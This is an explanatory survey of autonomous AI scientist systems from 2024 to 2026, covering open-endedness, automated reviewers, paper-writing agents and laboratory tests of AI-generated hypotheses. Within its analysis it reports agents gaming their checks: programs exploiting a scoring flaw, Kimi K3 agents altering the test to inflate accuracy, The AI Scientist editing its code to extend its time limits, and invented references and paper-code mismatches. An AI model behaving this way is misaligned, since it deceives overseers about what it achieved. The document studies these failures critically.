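# Autonomous AI scientist systems, 2024 to 2026, and what they show about open-ended research agents

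## What is an AI scientist system, and what makes a research agent open-ended?

An AI scientist system uses language-model agents to carry out several stages of research, from idea to experiment to written result, with little human direction. Some began writing complete papers in 2024, mostly in machine learning, where experiments run on a computer. Others, often called co-scientists, propose hypotheses that people then test in the lab. Self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses experiments and robots carry them out in a loop, overlap with both.

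People use the names for these systems loosely. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) lists "hypothesis machines" and "virtual scientific collaborators" among the labels in use, and adds that current systems still operate under human supervision. Scripps AI Enablement's online directory, *The autonomous AI scientist landscape*, tracked 65 systems by mid-2026, but to be included a named system only has to take meaningful initiative in at least one of hypothesis generation, experiment design and analysis. Attempts to build an AI scientist also predate language models. Adam, a "robot scientist" of the 2000s, formed its own hypotheses about yeast genes, tested them in the laboratory and drew conclusions from the results, but its builders had fixed its model of the organism, its search space and its hardware beforehand.

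### Agents, scaffolds and checks

A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text. Connected to tools and run in a loop, it becomes an agent that can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. The scaffold, which many papers call a harness, is the program around the model that supplies the tools, the memory and the sequence of steps. Claude Code, in which Anthropic's models edit files and run commands, is an example. The scaffold matters when interpreting an agent's reported failures, because a reported limit applies to the model together with the system around it, and either can change (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*).

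A check is whatever decides whether a result counts, such as a proof checker, a held-out test, a laboratory measurement or a reviewer. A check is strict if the system cannot influence it and it rarely passes a wrong result. The proof assistant Lean comes close because the author writes the proof as code and a computer confirms that each step follows the rules of logic. But Lean certifies only the formal statement, so somebody still has to confirm that this statement matches the claim in the paper. A result that passes a reliable evaluator has strong support, but *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) points out that this route covers only the domains that have evaluators. Algorithms and proofs have them, but there is none for deciding whether a new theory of a disease is worth a year of someone's time. The check there is usually the opinion of a person or another language model.

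Reward hacking is scoring well on a measure without doing what its designers meant it to capture, whether or not the system intends it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that improves computer programs. Some of its candidate programs returned a type of data that the scoring function was not designed to handle, and the function wrongly gave them high scores. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the scoring function, so the case shows that reward hacking does not require the ability to change how programs are scored.

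### A definition of open-endedness

People had used "open-ended" for decades, mostly about evolution and artificial life, without agreeing on what it meant. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) proposed defining it relative to an observer. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as papers, designs or game strategies. The observer looks at them in order and keeps a statistical model that predicts later ones. The observer's error in predicting artifact $T$ after seeing only the first $t$ artifacts is $\ell(t,T)$.

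The system is *novel* to this observer if

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

Freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment, pick any later artifact, and a still less predictable one comes after it. The system is *learnable* if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

A system is open-ended if the artifacts it produces are both novel and learnable to an observer. Novelty means that the observer's prediction error grows for artifacts further ahead of a fixed point in the system's history. Learnability means that an observer who has seen more of that history predicts any given artifact better.

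Two television sets show why the definition requires both novelty and learnability. One shows uniform random noise, which stops being novel once an observer has learned its distribution. The other occasionally switches to a random channel unrelated to the last. It keeps surprising the observer, but it isn't learnable because the earlier channels don't help predict the next one. Hughes and colleagues give a research lab as an example that meets both conditions. For a student elsewhere who reads the lab's papers, there is always a later paper that would be more surprising, and reading the earlier papers always helps with the current one.

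Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer and the time span. To an expert, the Go program AlphaGo was open-ended over its training because it kept finding strategies that beat strong players, who improved by studying them. It would not be open-ended to an oracle that already knew perfect play and would find nothing new in it, or to an average club player, who would at some point stop being able to learn from it. Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if it meets the definition up to some time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent trained on a huge range of simulated 3D tasks, whose novelty began to level off after about a month of training. No finite run could confirm that a system is open-ended without limit.

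Neither inequality requires a system's output to be true. A system that produced plausible, varied but false papers could satisfy both for a reader who did not check them. Whether an open-ended search finds anything real depends on how its results are checked.

AlphaGo also shows that the formal definition of open-endedness is broader than what people usually mean by an open-ended research agent. It played one game with fixed rules and a clear measure of winning, and Hughes and colleagues themselves class it as narrow. The definition requires a system to keep producing things that an observer finds new and can still learn from. For research agents, it helps to add the condition that no fixed target ends the search.

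Hughes and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models of the time were not open-ended by themselves, because a model trained on a fixed dataset eventually stops surprising an observer who can model that dataset. They allowed that a model could still be open-ended if it recombined ideas in its context under some external measure of validity. Builders of AI scientist systems attempt roughly this. The scaffold organizes the recombination, and the check serves as the measure.

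### What people supply

Before a research system starts, people can give it four things: the question, the search space (the set of answers it may try), the score that ranks those answers, and the stopping point.

The kissing problem in geometry asks how many unit spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. To use AlphaEvolve on it, a mathematician states the problem, writes a crude starting program, and marks the code the system may change. The mathematician also sets a computing budget and supplies an evaluation function, which has to reject overlapping spheres and count the rest. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) write that the human defines the "What?" and the system figures out the "How?".

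A system is a narrow tool when people have fixed all four for it. Its narrowness comes more from the job than from the software. Novikov and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to over 50 mathematical problems and to scheduling in Google's data centers, but each job came with its own evaluation function. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) reports a use of AlphaEvolve in algebraic geometry and notes that the meaning of the functions it found is inseparable from the test set, features, score penalties and stopping rule that people chose.

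AlphaEvolve is useful to compare with two systems that, unlike it, are usually called AI scientists. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Co-Scientist, which generates hypotheses. The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI and university partners, writes machine-learning papers. The table covers its later version, which works without human-written starting code and which Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) present in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*.

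| | AlphaEvolve | Co-Scientist | The AI Scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models described | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro | Gemini 2.0 | Mainly OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Question | The user states it | A scientist states a research goal | People name a subfield or theme; the system picks the question |
| Search space | The user's program, with marked blocks | Hypotheses within any limits the scientist sets | Experiments that the system codes itself, on available datasets |
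| Score | The user's evaluation function | The system's own tournament between hypotheses, on default criteria that the scientist can adjust | Language models that pick the best experiments and review the paper |
| Stopping point | A computing budget | A supervising agent decides | Preset criteria and a computing budget |
| People during a run | Not needed | Can steer, object and add ideas | Not needed, though people picked the best outputs for the main test |

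AlphaEvolve, run this way, is a narrow tool. The other two are open-ended in part, and in different parts.

How open-ended Co-Scientist is depends on the task, though a scientist set the question in both of these examples. For drug repurposing, Gottweis and colleagues confined it to a list of 2,300 approved drugs across 34 cancer types, a large but finite search. For a question about how certain genetic elements spread between bacterial species, it had only a little background information and no list of possible answers.

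The AI Scientist goes further in choosing its own question, but less far in other respects. *The AI Scientist* (2024) has "open-ended scientific discovery" in its subtitle, and the first version could explore any direction, but it had to start from a human-written code template that reproduced a small training run. The later version dropped the template but still moves through four stages set by its designers. A run takes between a few hours and a little over fifteen hours, and ends in a paper. By the definition above, one such run could be at most finitely open-ended.

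In both systems, language models do the scoring. Nobody has to write an evaluation function for "a good hypothesis", but the systems also lose the strict check that such a function would provide. Gottweis and colleagues say that their tournament rating is an automatic evaluation that isn't based on independent ground truth. SAGA, a system listed in the Scripps directory, goes further and evolves its own objective functions for scientific design problems.

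The most open-ended case among these sources is the experiment that Gusev and Bernal Neira ran in the late summer of 2026. They gave groups of off-the-shelf agents, mostly running GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, a collection of papers, computing tools, and an instruction to make real progress and not stop. The scope they set could be as wide as a whole field, and the agents chose the problems. The researchers used no evaluation function, but they set rules on process, such as having a fresh agent review every result, and decided when to ask the agents for papers.

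Most systems called AI scientists are only partly open-ended. Gusev and Bernal Neira reviewed the systems most relevant to their own and found that each had at least one of five features: a human-chosen problem, a human-built search space or dataset, a score that a program can compute, a fixed stopping point, or a person who corrects the science during the run. They have an interest in making their own runs look new, but their claim is easy to check against the builders' own descriptions, and it holds for all three systems in the table.

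### Autonomy is a separate property

The last item on that list, a person who corrects the science along the way, concerns what people do during a run, which determines how autonomous the system is. The other four concern what people fixed before the run, which mostly determines how open-ended it is. A system can be very autonomous without being very open-ended, or the reverse.

AlphaEvolve is highly autonomous, since it can work for days and generate tens of thousands of programs without intervention, but a person wrote the question those programs answer and the score used to judge them. Adam was similar. Co-Scientist is less autonomous, because its designers built it to work with a scientist who can redirect it at any time, but it explores hypotheses that nobody listed beforehand.

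Closed search and open-ended research are easy to confuse because people often do the open-ended part outside the software. Bäuerle and colleagues watched 11 mathematicians use AlphaEvolve for three months, over more than 2,300 experiments. The mathematicians did the open-ended research by rewriting their problem statements and scoring functions as results came in, because they did not fully know what they wanted until they saw what the system did with their first attempt. AlphaEvolve ran a closed search on each version they gave it.

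### Why the record matters

Anyone who uses a system where mistakes are serious needs assurance, meaning a reasoned case, backed by evidence, that the system will stay within stated limits of harm in a stated use. For a narrow tool, an inspector can build much of that case beforehand by studying the search space and testing whether bad outputs can score well. An agent valued for finding what nobody specified is hard to vouch for in advance because, under the novelty condition, an inspector who stops observing at time $t$ will always meet later outputs that are harder to predict than any seen so far. Hughes and colleagues call open-ended systems "increasingly unpredictable by design". Learnability offers some help, but only to an inspector who keeps watching and can keep up, and Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that they would need months to review what their agents produced in a few weeks.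 But unpredictable content need not bring unpredictable harm. An agent that can only submit proofs to a checker may be quite unpredictable and still fairly safe to run. How far unpredictable content leads to unpredictable harm in practice is an empirical question, and AI scientist systems provide the fullest record so far of how agents behave when their task is to find something new.

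## How do paper-writing systems work, and what have they produced?

A preprint introduced The AI Scientist in August 2024. A second version followed in 2025, and in March 2026 *Nature* published a paper that covers both versions. The user names a subfield of machine learning, and hours later the system returns a complete paper with figures, references and a review of its own work.

### From an idea to a paper

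The system starts by building an archive of ideas. It prompts a language model to act as an ambitious PhD student, gives it the ideas already in the archive, and has it propose new ones that vary or extend them. In the first version, each entry holds a title, a hypothesis, an experimental plan, and the model's own ratings of how interesting, novel and feasible the idea is. Yamada and colleagues took the archive method from earlier open-endedness algorithms, which keep a varied collection of past results as raw material for new ones.

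A literature filter then discards ideas that look too similar to published work. The model queries Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, reads the abstracts of the top ten results, and can refine its search for up to ten rounds. The prompt, which Yamada and colleagues reproduce, instructs the model to be a harsh critic and to call an idea novel if it has searched enough and found no paper with significant overlap. An old idea under an unfamiliar name could therefore get through.

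The two versions differ most in how they run experiments. The first edits a program that people wrote and runs up to five experiments in order, with up to four attempts at fixing each one that crashes. The second writes its own code and searches a tree in which each node is one attempt at an experiment. Claude Sonnet 4 writes a plan and a script, which runs for up to an hour. The system marks the node as buggy if the script crashes, or if it finishes but GPT-4o finds a misleading or unlabeled plot. The system then extends several nodes in parallel. Sometimes it picks a buggy node and tries to repair it. Otherwise, GPT-4o picks the working node that looks most promising, and Claude writes a refinement.

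The search passes through four stages, each with its own tree:

1. A preliminary investigation, which ends when a basic prototype runs.
2. Hyperparameter tuning, which adjusts settings such as the learning rate until training settles down and the code works on at least two datasets.
3. The main research agenda, which continues until the computing budget for the stage runs out.
4. Ablation studies, which remove parts of the method one at a time to see what each contributes, again until the budget runs out.

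After each stage, a language model chooses the best node as the root of the next tree, and the system abandons the other branches. This choice depends partly on metrics that a language model defines right after it settles on the idea. Extra nodes repeat an experiment with different random seeds so the paper can report an average and a spread.

A reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1 writes a formatted manuscript from the notes and plots, then revises it several times. The system runs up to 20 rounds of searches for references and writes a short justification for each one it adds. GPT-4o checks that the captions match the figures.

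### The Automated Reviewer

In the last step, OpenAI's o4-mini reviews the paper in five separate calls, using the reviewer guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Each call produces scores and a verdict. Another call fills the role of area chair, the senior reviewer who settles disagreements, and merges the five reviews into one decision.

Yamada and colleagues tested this reviewer on submissions to ICLR, another leading conference, which publishes its rejections as well as its acceptances. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects, so guessing scores about 50%. The Automated Reviewer scored 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024, some of which o4-mini may have seen in training, and 66% on papers from 2025, after its training data ended. The human figure, also 66%, comes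 from a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS in which two committees independently judged about a tenth of the submissions.

The totals match, but the Automated Reviewer and the human committees tended to make opposite kinds of error. The Automated Reviewer's false positive rate, the share of rejected papers that it would have accepted, was 45% on the older papers and 52% on the newer ones, compared with 17% for the human committees. The human committees turned down 52% of the papers that the other committee accepted, while the Automated Reviewer turned down 17% of accepted papers.

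About half of the papers ICLR rejected would therefore have got past the Automated Reviewer, so its approval is weak evidence. On the 2025 papers, an "accept" from it multiplies the odds that the conference accepted the paper by 0.83/0.52, or about 1.6. For a human committee the factor is 0.48/0.17, or about 2.8. If one paper in ten deserved acceptance, about 15% of the papers the Automated Reviewer accepted would deserve it, against 24% for the humans. Its rejections carry more information than human ones, so it is more useful for screening out weak papers than for confirming good ones.

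Some of the gap may reflect strictness rather than skill, since a committee that accepts few papers will have few false positives. Yamada and colleagues also acknowledge that the comparison is inexact because the two sets of papers came from different conferences. Leniency matters less when the reviewer only ranks papers, and they mostly use it this way, to show that scores rise with newer models and with more experiments per paper. A more basic limit is that the reviewer reads the manuscript but never runs the code, so nothing in the review process would reveal that a paper describes an experiment the program did not perform.

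### The workshop test

In 2025 the team submitted three papers by the system's second version for human review at an ICLR workshop called I Can't Believe It's Not Better, which looks for cases where deep learning falls short, including ideas that failed to improve it. The team gave the system the workshop's theme and had it do the work from idea to manuscript. The ICLR leadership, the workshop organizers and a university ethics board had agreed to the submissions. Reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers were AI-generated, but not which, and they could decline to review such papers.

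One paper, which reported a negative result about obstacles to making neural networks generalize better, received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold and, by Sakana AI's count, higher than 55% of the human-authored papers. The organizers said they would very likely have accepted it. The team then withdrew the paper, as it had agreed beforehand to do with every submission. The other two papers fell short. The workshop was open to papers about ideas that didn't work, which most venues are less likely to accept.

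The workshop was also fairly easy to get into, accepting 70% of submissions against 32% for the main conference. One of the three papers was accepted, which is below the workshop's own rate, but three papers are far too few to conclude anything from that, because three average submissions would have one or none accepted about one time in five. The team's own researchers read all three papers and judged that one met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's.

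Nobody edited the papers, but the team kept only the most promising outputs at each stage. It picked the final three by whether the idea fit the theme, the code ran and correctly implemented the idea, and the formatting was right. Yamada and colleagues reply that without this filtering the system would still have produced the same papers, along with others, at a greater total cost. They are right, so the test is good evidence that the system *can* produce a workshop-level paper. It is little evidence of how often the system does so, which anyone planning to use its output needs to know.

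The people who selected the papers also did some of the scientific work. Yamada and colleagues list incorrect implementation of the main idea among the system's common failures. A reviewer who sees only the manuscript is likely to miss this kind of error, but here people screened it out by checking the code. Human research groups also drop failed projects before submission, but they are selecting from their own work. In the workshop test, the system's builders helped make the selection, so the reviewers were judging the builders' choices as well as the system's work.

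*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a system without this filter. The system gives its agents only a broad research area, keeps all their outputs, and supplies the records an outsider would need to recompute the results. The paper also cites an independent evaluation of The AI Scientist that found weak literature review and frequent experiment failures.

### ScientistTwo

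The strongest published numbers for a paper-writing system come from *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Google Cloud AI Research. The team gave its system 107 problems, each from a paper recently accepted at NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML, and asked it to improve on the published method. The system ran mostly on Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8.

ScientistTwo lists the weaknesses of the existing method, generates ideas for fixing them, and ranks the ideas by novelty. A coding agent tries the top ones on a small part of the benchmark. A critic agent drops the ideas that do much worse than the published method, sends the promising ones back for more engineering, and moves the winners to the full benchmark. The system uses the logs of successes and failures to generate more ideas, runs ablation studies on the best one, and drafts a paper. ScholarPeer, an automated reviewer,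 scores the draft. If the score is below 8 out of 10, the system plans and runs extra experiments to answer the criticisms, then rewrites the paper.

It beat the published method on 86 of the 107 problems. On the 33 problems for which Nam and colleagues analyzed costs, each took two to three days and cost $3,765 on average. The average improvement was 25.2%, but the median was 7.7%, because a few very large gains pull the average up. One of the team's showcase results, a forecasting method called DynaSpec-RAG, cut the average squared error across seven datasets by only about 2.5% compared with the method it started from, and did slightly worse on one of the seven.

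Two automated reviewers graded the papers. ScholarPeer, which had also guided the revisions, gave an average score of 7.5 and would have accepted 91.9%. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which the system never used, gave an average of 5.7 and would have accepted 72.1%. The effect of having a reviewer inside the system is clearest in the ICML 2026 problems, where Nam and colleagues scored the papers after each round of revision. The source papers for those problems were spotlights, a distinction ICML gives some accepted papers.

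| | ScholarPeer (used inside the system) | Stanford reviewer (held out) |
|---|---|---|
| The human spotlight papers | 6.9, accepts 79.7% | 6.1, accepts 96.9% |
| ScientistTwo, no review rounds | 5.2, accepts 46.9% | 5.6, accepts 49.0% |
| ScientistTwo, one round | 6.9, accepts 79.6% | 5.8, accepts 73.5% |
| ScientistTwo, two rounds | 7.6, accepts 93.9% | 5.7, accepts 69.4% |

The first round seems to have produced a real improvement, since the held-out reviewer's acceptance rate rose by half. The second round raised the ScholarPeer score by another 0.7 but did not improve the held-out one. The finished papers score higher than the human spotlight papers they started from when ScholarPeer grades them, but lower when the Stanford reviewer does. Nam and colleagues acknowledge this, calling ScholarPeer an in-distribution evaluation. The comparison also excludes the 21 problems on which the system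 made no progress, because they produced no papers to grade.

Nine experienced human reviewers read the 33 papers from the NeurIPS problems alongside accepted human papers. They scored ScientistTwo's papers 3.0 overall on a five-point scale where 3 means parity. They preferred ScientistTwo's choice of baselines and benchmarks (3.5) and very slightly preferred the humans' methods (2.9). This is better evidence than the automated scores, although ScientistTwo's builders ran both evaluations.

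For each problem, people had also already picked a question worth asking, assembled the datasets, settled on the metrics and supplied a working method to beat. Of the four things that people can fix in advance, the question and the score were fixed, which left mainly the method open. Having a fixed score makes the 86 of 107 stronger evidence, because it rests on measured performance rather than a reviewer's opinion. But the result only supports a claim about improving methods for problems that somebody else had posed. Nam and colleagues say that the system does not yet consistently reach the level of papers with major conceptual breakthroughs. Gusev and Bernal Neira add that most of the evidence comes from the system's builders and that they found no public release of it.

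The audit of ScientistTwo's papers and code reveals more about its errors than the review scores do. It follows a procedure from ScientistOne, an earlier system built around verifiable claims. The Stanford reviewer gave ScientistOne's 21 papers an average score of 4.1 and would have accepted none of them. The audit checks whether rerunning the code reproduces the reported scores, whether the code follows the task's rules, whether the references exist, and whether the paper describes what the code does. With three correction agents switched off, the scores were reproduced in all cases, but Nam and colleagues found one case of reward hacking in 50 papers, 19 invented references out of 1,840, and 11 papers whose method section did not match the code. With the agents on, every paper passed every check.

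About one paper in five had a mismatch between paper and code, which is a lot, and the correction agents removed these mismatches. But Nam and colleagues built those agents to meet the audit's criteria, so the clean result applies only to the faults the audit covers.

### The Agentic Scientist

Sakana AI released a successor to The AI Scientist in October 2026. Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) write in *The Agentic Scientist* that the earlier versions checked only loosely whether an experiment implemented its idea. In the new system, an agent that can read files but not run experiments first writes a contract containing a falsifiable hypothesis, a plan, and a checklist that the implementation has to satisfy. A second agent carries out the contract within a fixed number of evaluations. The system tracks separately whether an attempt satisfied the checklist and whether it beat the best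 score so far, so a program can become the current best without satisfying the whole checklist. After the search, the system runs ablations and writes a paper with a map from each claim to the result behind it. An auditing agent checks for overstatement.

A development version of the system helped write a paper that ALIFE 2026, an artificial-life conference, accepted as a talk. The paper is about Error Diffusion, a way of training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard method. The original form of Error Diffusion handled only yes-or-no classification, and the system found a way to extend it to many classes. People chose the direction, baseline, benchmarks and initial checklist, and halfway through they moved the method to a new kind of task. The reviewers recommended a strong accept, a weak accept and a weak reject.

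Lange and colleagues counted the human edits, which few teams do. Before submission, people added text equal to 17.5% of the draft's length and deleted 10.7%. After peer review they added another 32.8% and deleted 15.6%. Some of these edits changed the science. The draft said that the new method significantly exceeded a standard one, but the researchers found that the two performed comparably and corrected the text to say so. They also removed several citations that did not support the sentences they were attached to, and added a missing citation to the original work on Error Diffusion. The paper was accepted at a more demanding venue than the 2025 workshop, but with far more human help, so the two acceptances do not show a trend in autonomous work.

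The team also ran 70 campaigns without that kind of help, on five tasks and 14 combinations of model and coding program, and graded the papers with the o4-mini reviewer described above. Within tasks, papers whose methods performed better tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.44, though one task showed almost no relationship. This is only modest support for the reviewer, because it could read the performance figures in the papers.

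The best result among the longer case studies was an improvement to a method that compresses documents into small add-ons for a language model, so that the model can answer questions without rereading the text. The method worked badly when a long document contained several similar facts. The system traced the problem to how the add-ons were combined and made the combination depend on the question, which raised accuracy on a synthetic test from around 50% to 98%. In another study, the system raised a small model's accuracy on held-out mathematics problems from 47.8% to as much as 68.0%, mainly by re-implementing and combining techniques from recent papers. This is useful engineering, but Lange and colleagues say that the gains did not come from new mechanisms.

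The mathematics study also showed that the checklists were incomplete. When the team repeated it with Kimi K3 as the model, the agent in two of three runs changed how its program was tested, for instance by sampling several answers and taking a majority vote. This raised the reported accuracy without improving the training method. The instructions asked for a better training algorithm but didn't say that the test must stay fixed, and no checklist item covered this. The programs passed the automatic checks, and the researchers found them only by reviewing the runs by hand. The first AI Scientist had done something similar when it edited its own code to extend its time limits.

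### The Purdue swarm experiment

All of these systems start from a theme, a published paper or a prepared task, and follow steps that their designers laid out. In September 2026, Gusev and Bernal Neira, at Purdue University, removed nearly all of this structure. They had spent months building research tools with a person closely involved, but the tools never produced a body of work worth judging. So they gave ordinary coding agents little more than a scope and an instruction to keep going. The agents mostly gathered their own collection of papers, and the researchers supplied no scientific ideas and corrected none.

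The runs covered five theoretical areas, from optimization to the kinetics of aggregating particles. They also covered catalysis, where the agents could only propose experiments. Everything ran on one machine, using subscriptions costing $800 a month. The first four weeks would have cost more than $15,000 at the providers' pay-per-use prices.

The output consists of 45 potential papers and 8 proposed experimental programs, nearly 1,700 pages in all. Twenty-two of the papers are complete drafts, nine share one long summary document, and 14 exist only as notes. Most of the claimed results are ordinary advances, such as a sharper bound or an exact algorithm for a special case. A few are more ambitious. In one draft, the agents claim to disprove a published conjecture in optimization, with the main result proved in Lean. They also report finding two faults in a published analysis of a quantum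 algorithm.

It is still mostly unknown how much of this is right. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they have checked so far, but they had not yet confirmed that the Lean statements match what the drafts claim. They estimate that reviewing all 53 items at three working days each would take one person about 160 working days, or more than seven months, and they think three days is probably too short. At pay-per-use prices, computing for the Purdue drafts costs more than $330 per potential paper, a small fraction of ScientistTwo's cost per problem. But that money buys a draft that someone still has to read, whereas ScientistTwo's cost covers a tested improvement on a benchmark.

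The experiment deals with selection better than the workshop test did, because the researchers released the whole corpus as it stood on September 25, including the notes that never became papers. An outsider could draw a random sample from it and measure the error rate. The researchers still chose which of the agents' topics to write up, partly on the agents' own recommendations. They also picked fields close to their own or their colleagues' work, mostly theoretical ones that need little computing, so the results may not carry over to experimental subjects.

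One episode shows how a check that looks strict can miss an error. The agents had built a program that computes lower bounds for hard optimization problems and issues a certificate with each bound for a separate checker to verify. They first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark problems. An agent later audited the work and found that the checker had accepted steps it should have rejected. The agents repaired the software and withdrew the claim. Of the original bounds, 188 survived, and a fresh run certified 203. The rejected bounds had invalid proofs, though none turned out to be false.

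The two teams disagree about how much the scaffold matters. Lange and colleagues conclude that reliable autonomy depends on the layer that coordinates the agents as well as on the model. Gusev and Bernal Neira came to think that the structure they kept adding mostly hindered the work. Neither team ran the same model on the same problems with and without a research scaffold, which would be needed to settle the question. The Sakana data slightly support Gusev and Bernal Neira's view. Changing the coding program made little difference compared with changing the model, and letting parallel workers share what they had learned sped up the search without a statistically significant gain in the final score. But those tests all ran inside Sakana's scaffold, and a high score does not show that a paper is reliable. Some of the Kimi K3 programs had inflated scores because they had changed the test. After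 the researchers excluded those programs, the Kimi K3 runs still reached high scores faster and more consistently than the others.

At Purdue, agents found every error known so far before a person had looked at the work. Gusev and Bernal Neira do not take this as proof that agents review better than people, because they never had people review the same material independently.

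## Do the hypotheses of AI co-scientists hold up in the laboratory?

Testing a hypothesis about a disease can take weeks or months of laboratory work, whereas a computer can test many machine-learning ideas within hours. People therefore test only a few of the hypotheses that a co-scientist produces. The best-known results come from Google's Co-Scientist, which a preprint introduced in February 2025, and from Robin, built by the nonprofit FutureHouse. *Nature* published papers on both in May 2026, but the systems they describe ran on much older models. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists Gemini 2.0 for Co-Scientist, and OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 for Robin.

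### How Co-Scientist ranks its hypotheses

A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language. A supervising agent breaks it into tasks for six specialized agents, which Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes:

- The generation agent searches the literature and proposes the first hypotheses.
- The proximity agent groups similar hypotheses, which helps keep the search varied.
- The reflection agent reviews each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty.
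- The ranking agent runs a tournament in which hypotheses compete in pairs.
- The evolution agent refines and combines the hypotheses that do well.
- The meta-review agent looks for lessons in the debates, passes them back to the system, and writes the final proposal.

Google DeepMind says that most of the computing goes into verifying hypotheses. Verification here means comparing claims with published papers and with databases of proteins and drug-like molecules. None of the six agents runs an experiment.

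In each match of the tournament, a language model compares two hypotheses, sometimes through a simulated debate, and picks a winner. The system turns the results into Elo ratings, which chess players use. If hypotheses $A$ and $B$ have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the standard Elo formula for the expected result for $A$ is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

If $A$ has a rating of 1200 and $B$ has 1400, the exponent is 200/400 = 0.5, and $10^{0.5}$ is about 3.16, so $E_A$ = 1/4.16, or about 24%. After the match, $A$'s rating changes by $K(S_A - E_A)$, where $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets how fast ratings change. With $K$ = 32, a common value in chess, a win would raise $A$'s rating by about 24 points and lower $B$'s by the same amount, while a loss would lower $A$'s by only about 8.

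The 24% is the chance that $A$ wins the comparison, not the chance that $A$ is true. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating would leave the win probabilities unchanged, and no particular rating means that a hypothesis is true. If every hypothesis in the pool were false, one of them would still come first. More matches make the ratings less noisy but don't remove a bias in the judge. If Gemini's judgments rest on an error about a protein, hypotheses that share the error will tend to keep winning.

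Gottweis and colleagues tested Co-Scientist's tournament ratings on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions with known answers. Higher-rated answers were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was right 78.4% of the time. This is decent evidence that the ratings track correctness on questions experts have already settled, but weaker evidence that they do so on questions nobody has answered. Google DeepMind says the tournament draws on principles used in AlphaGo, but the rules of Go determine who won, while a strict check of Co-Scientist's hypotheses has to come from the laboratory.

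### The laboratory tests of Co-Scientist

The first test looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukemia (AML), a cancer of the white blood cells. People chose the disease and asked for a drug that would stop AML cells from multiplying, particularly the MOLM-13 cell line, and for concentrations to try. Experts then reviewed the proposals and picked some to test.

Three of the five tested drugs that already had preclinical evidence inhibited AML cells. Two of these were pacritinib and binimetinib, an approved melanoma drug. Binimetinib's IC50, the concentration that produces half of the maximum inhibition, was as low as 7 nanomolar in AML cells. KIRA6, an experimental compound from a second group with no earlier evidence for use against AML, also inhibited the cells.

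The second group is more informative, because a drug with supporting evidence has a fair chance of working whoever proposes it. But even a success there is hard to interpret without a baseline, because many compounds kill cancer cells in a dish. To show that Co-Scientist chooses well, the laboratory would also have to test drugs picked at random from the same list, or picked by oncologists without the system. The treatments need rigorous preclinical and clinical assessment, according to the *Nature* paper, as reported by Nature Asia.

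The liver experiment included a small comparison of this kind. Gary Peltz's group at Stanford was looking for treatments for liver fibrosis, a progressive scarring. According to PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, the researchers asked Co-Scientist to explore epigenomic mechanisms, chemical changes that affect how active genes are without altering the DNA sequence. They used the response to a single prompt, so they did not rerun the system until they liked the result. But they had already narrowed the search considerably by specifying the type of mechanism.

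Co-Scientist proposed three kinds of epigenomic target for treating liver fibrosis. Peltz's group tested drugs against them in organoids, small pieces of liver tissue grown from human cells, and drugs against two of the three reduced fibrosis. Drugs against two other targets, which Peltz had picked himself, did not work. The result is encouraging, but the sample is tiny. If exactly two of the five choices could work, picking three at random would include both 30% of the time.

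In the third test, the laboratory work came first. José Penadés's team at Imperial College London studies capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands, pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria by packing themselves into virus-like particles. The team wanted to know how the same islands get into many different bacterial species. Its experiments had shown that the particles can pick up tails from different phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter, so a new tail lets it enter new hosts.

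The team had not yet published its finding when Google asked it to try Co-Scientist. Penadés explains in Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that the team deliberately chose a question it had already worked through. Co-Scientist returned five hypotheses, and its top-ranked one matched the team's finding.

This design has an advantage over the other two. Because the answer already existed, nobody could test only the promising proposals, and the top-ranked hypothesis had to be judged against that answer. The weakness is that the design covers only one question. Testing the system on a hundred solved but unpublished questions, chosen in advance, would give a success rate.

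Other groups have started to test the system's proposals. Galileo's *Ecco Co-Scientist, il “torneo” per scienziati (artificiali) di Google* describes work by Filippo Menolascina's group at the University of Edinburgh on resmetirom, a drug that helps only some patients with a fatty liver disease. Co-Scientist suggested that a molecule called NLRP3 links inflammation and metabolism in the disease, and the group's experiments supported the idea. Such reports are useful, but a failed hypothesis would be much less likely to make the news.

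### Robin and macular degeneration

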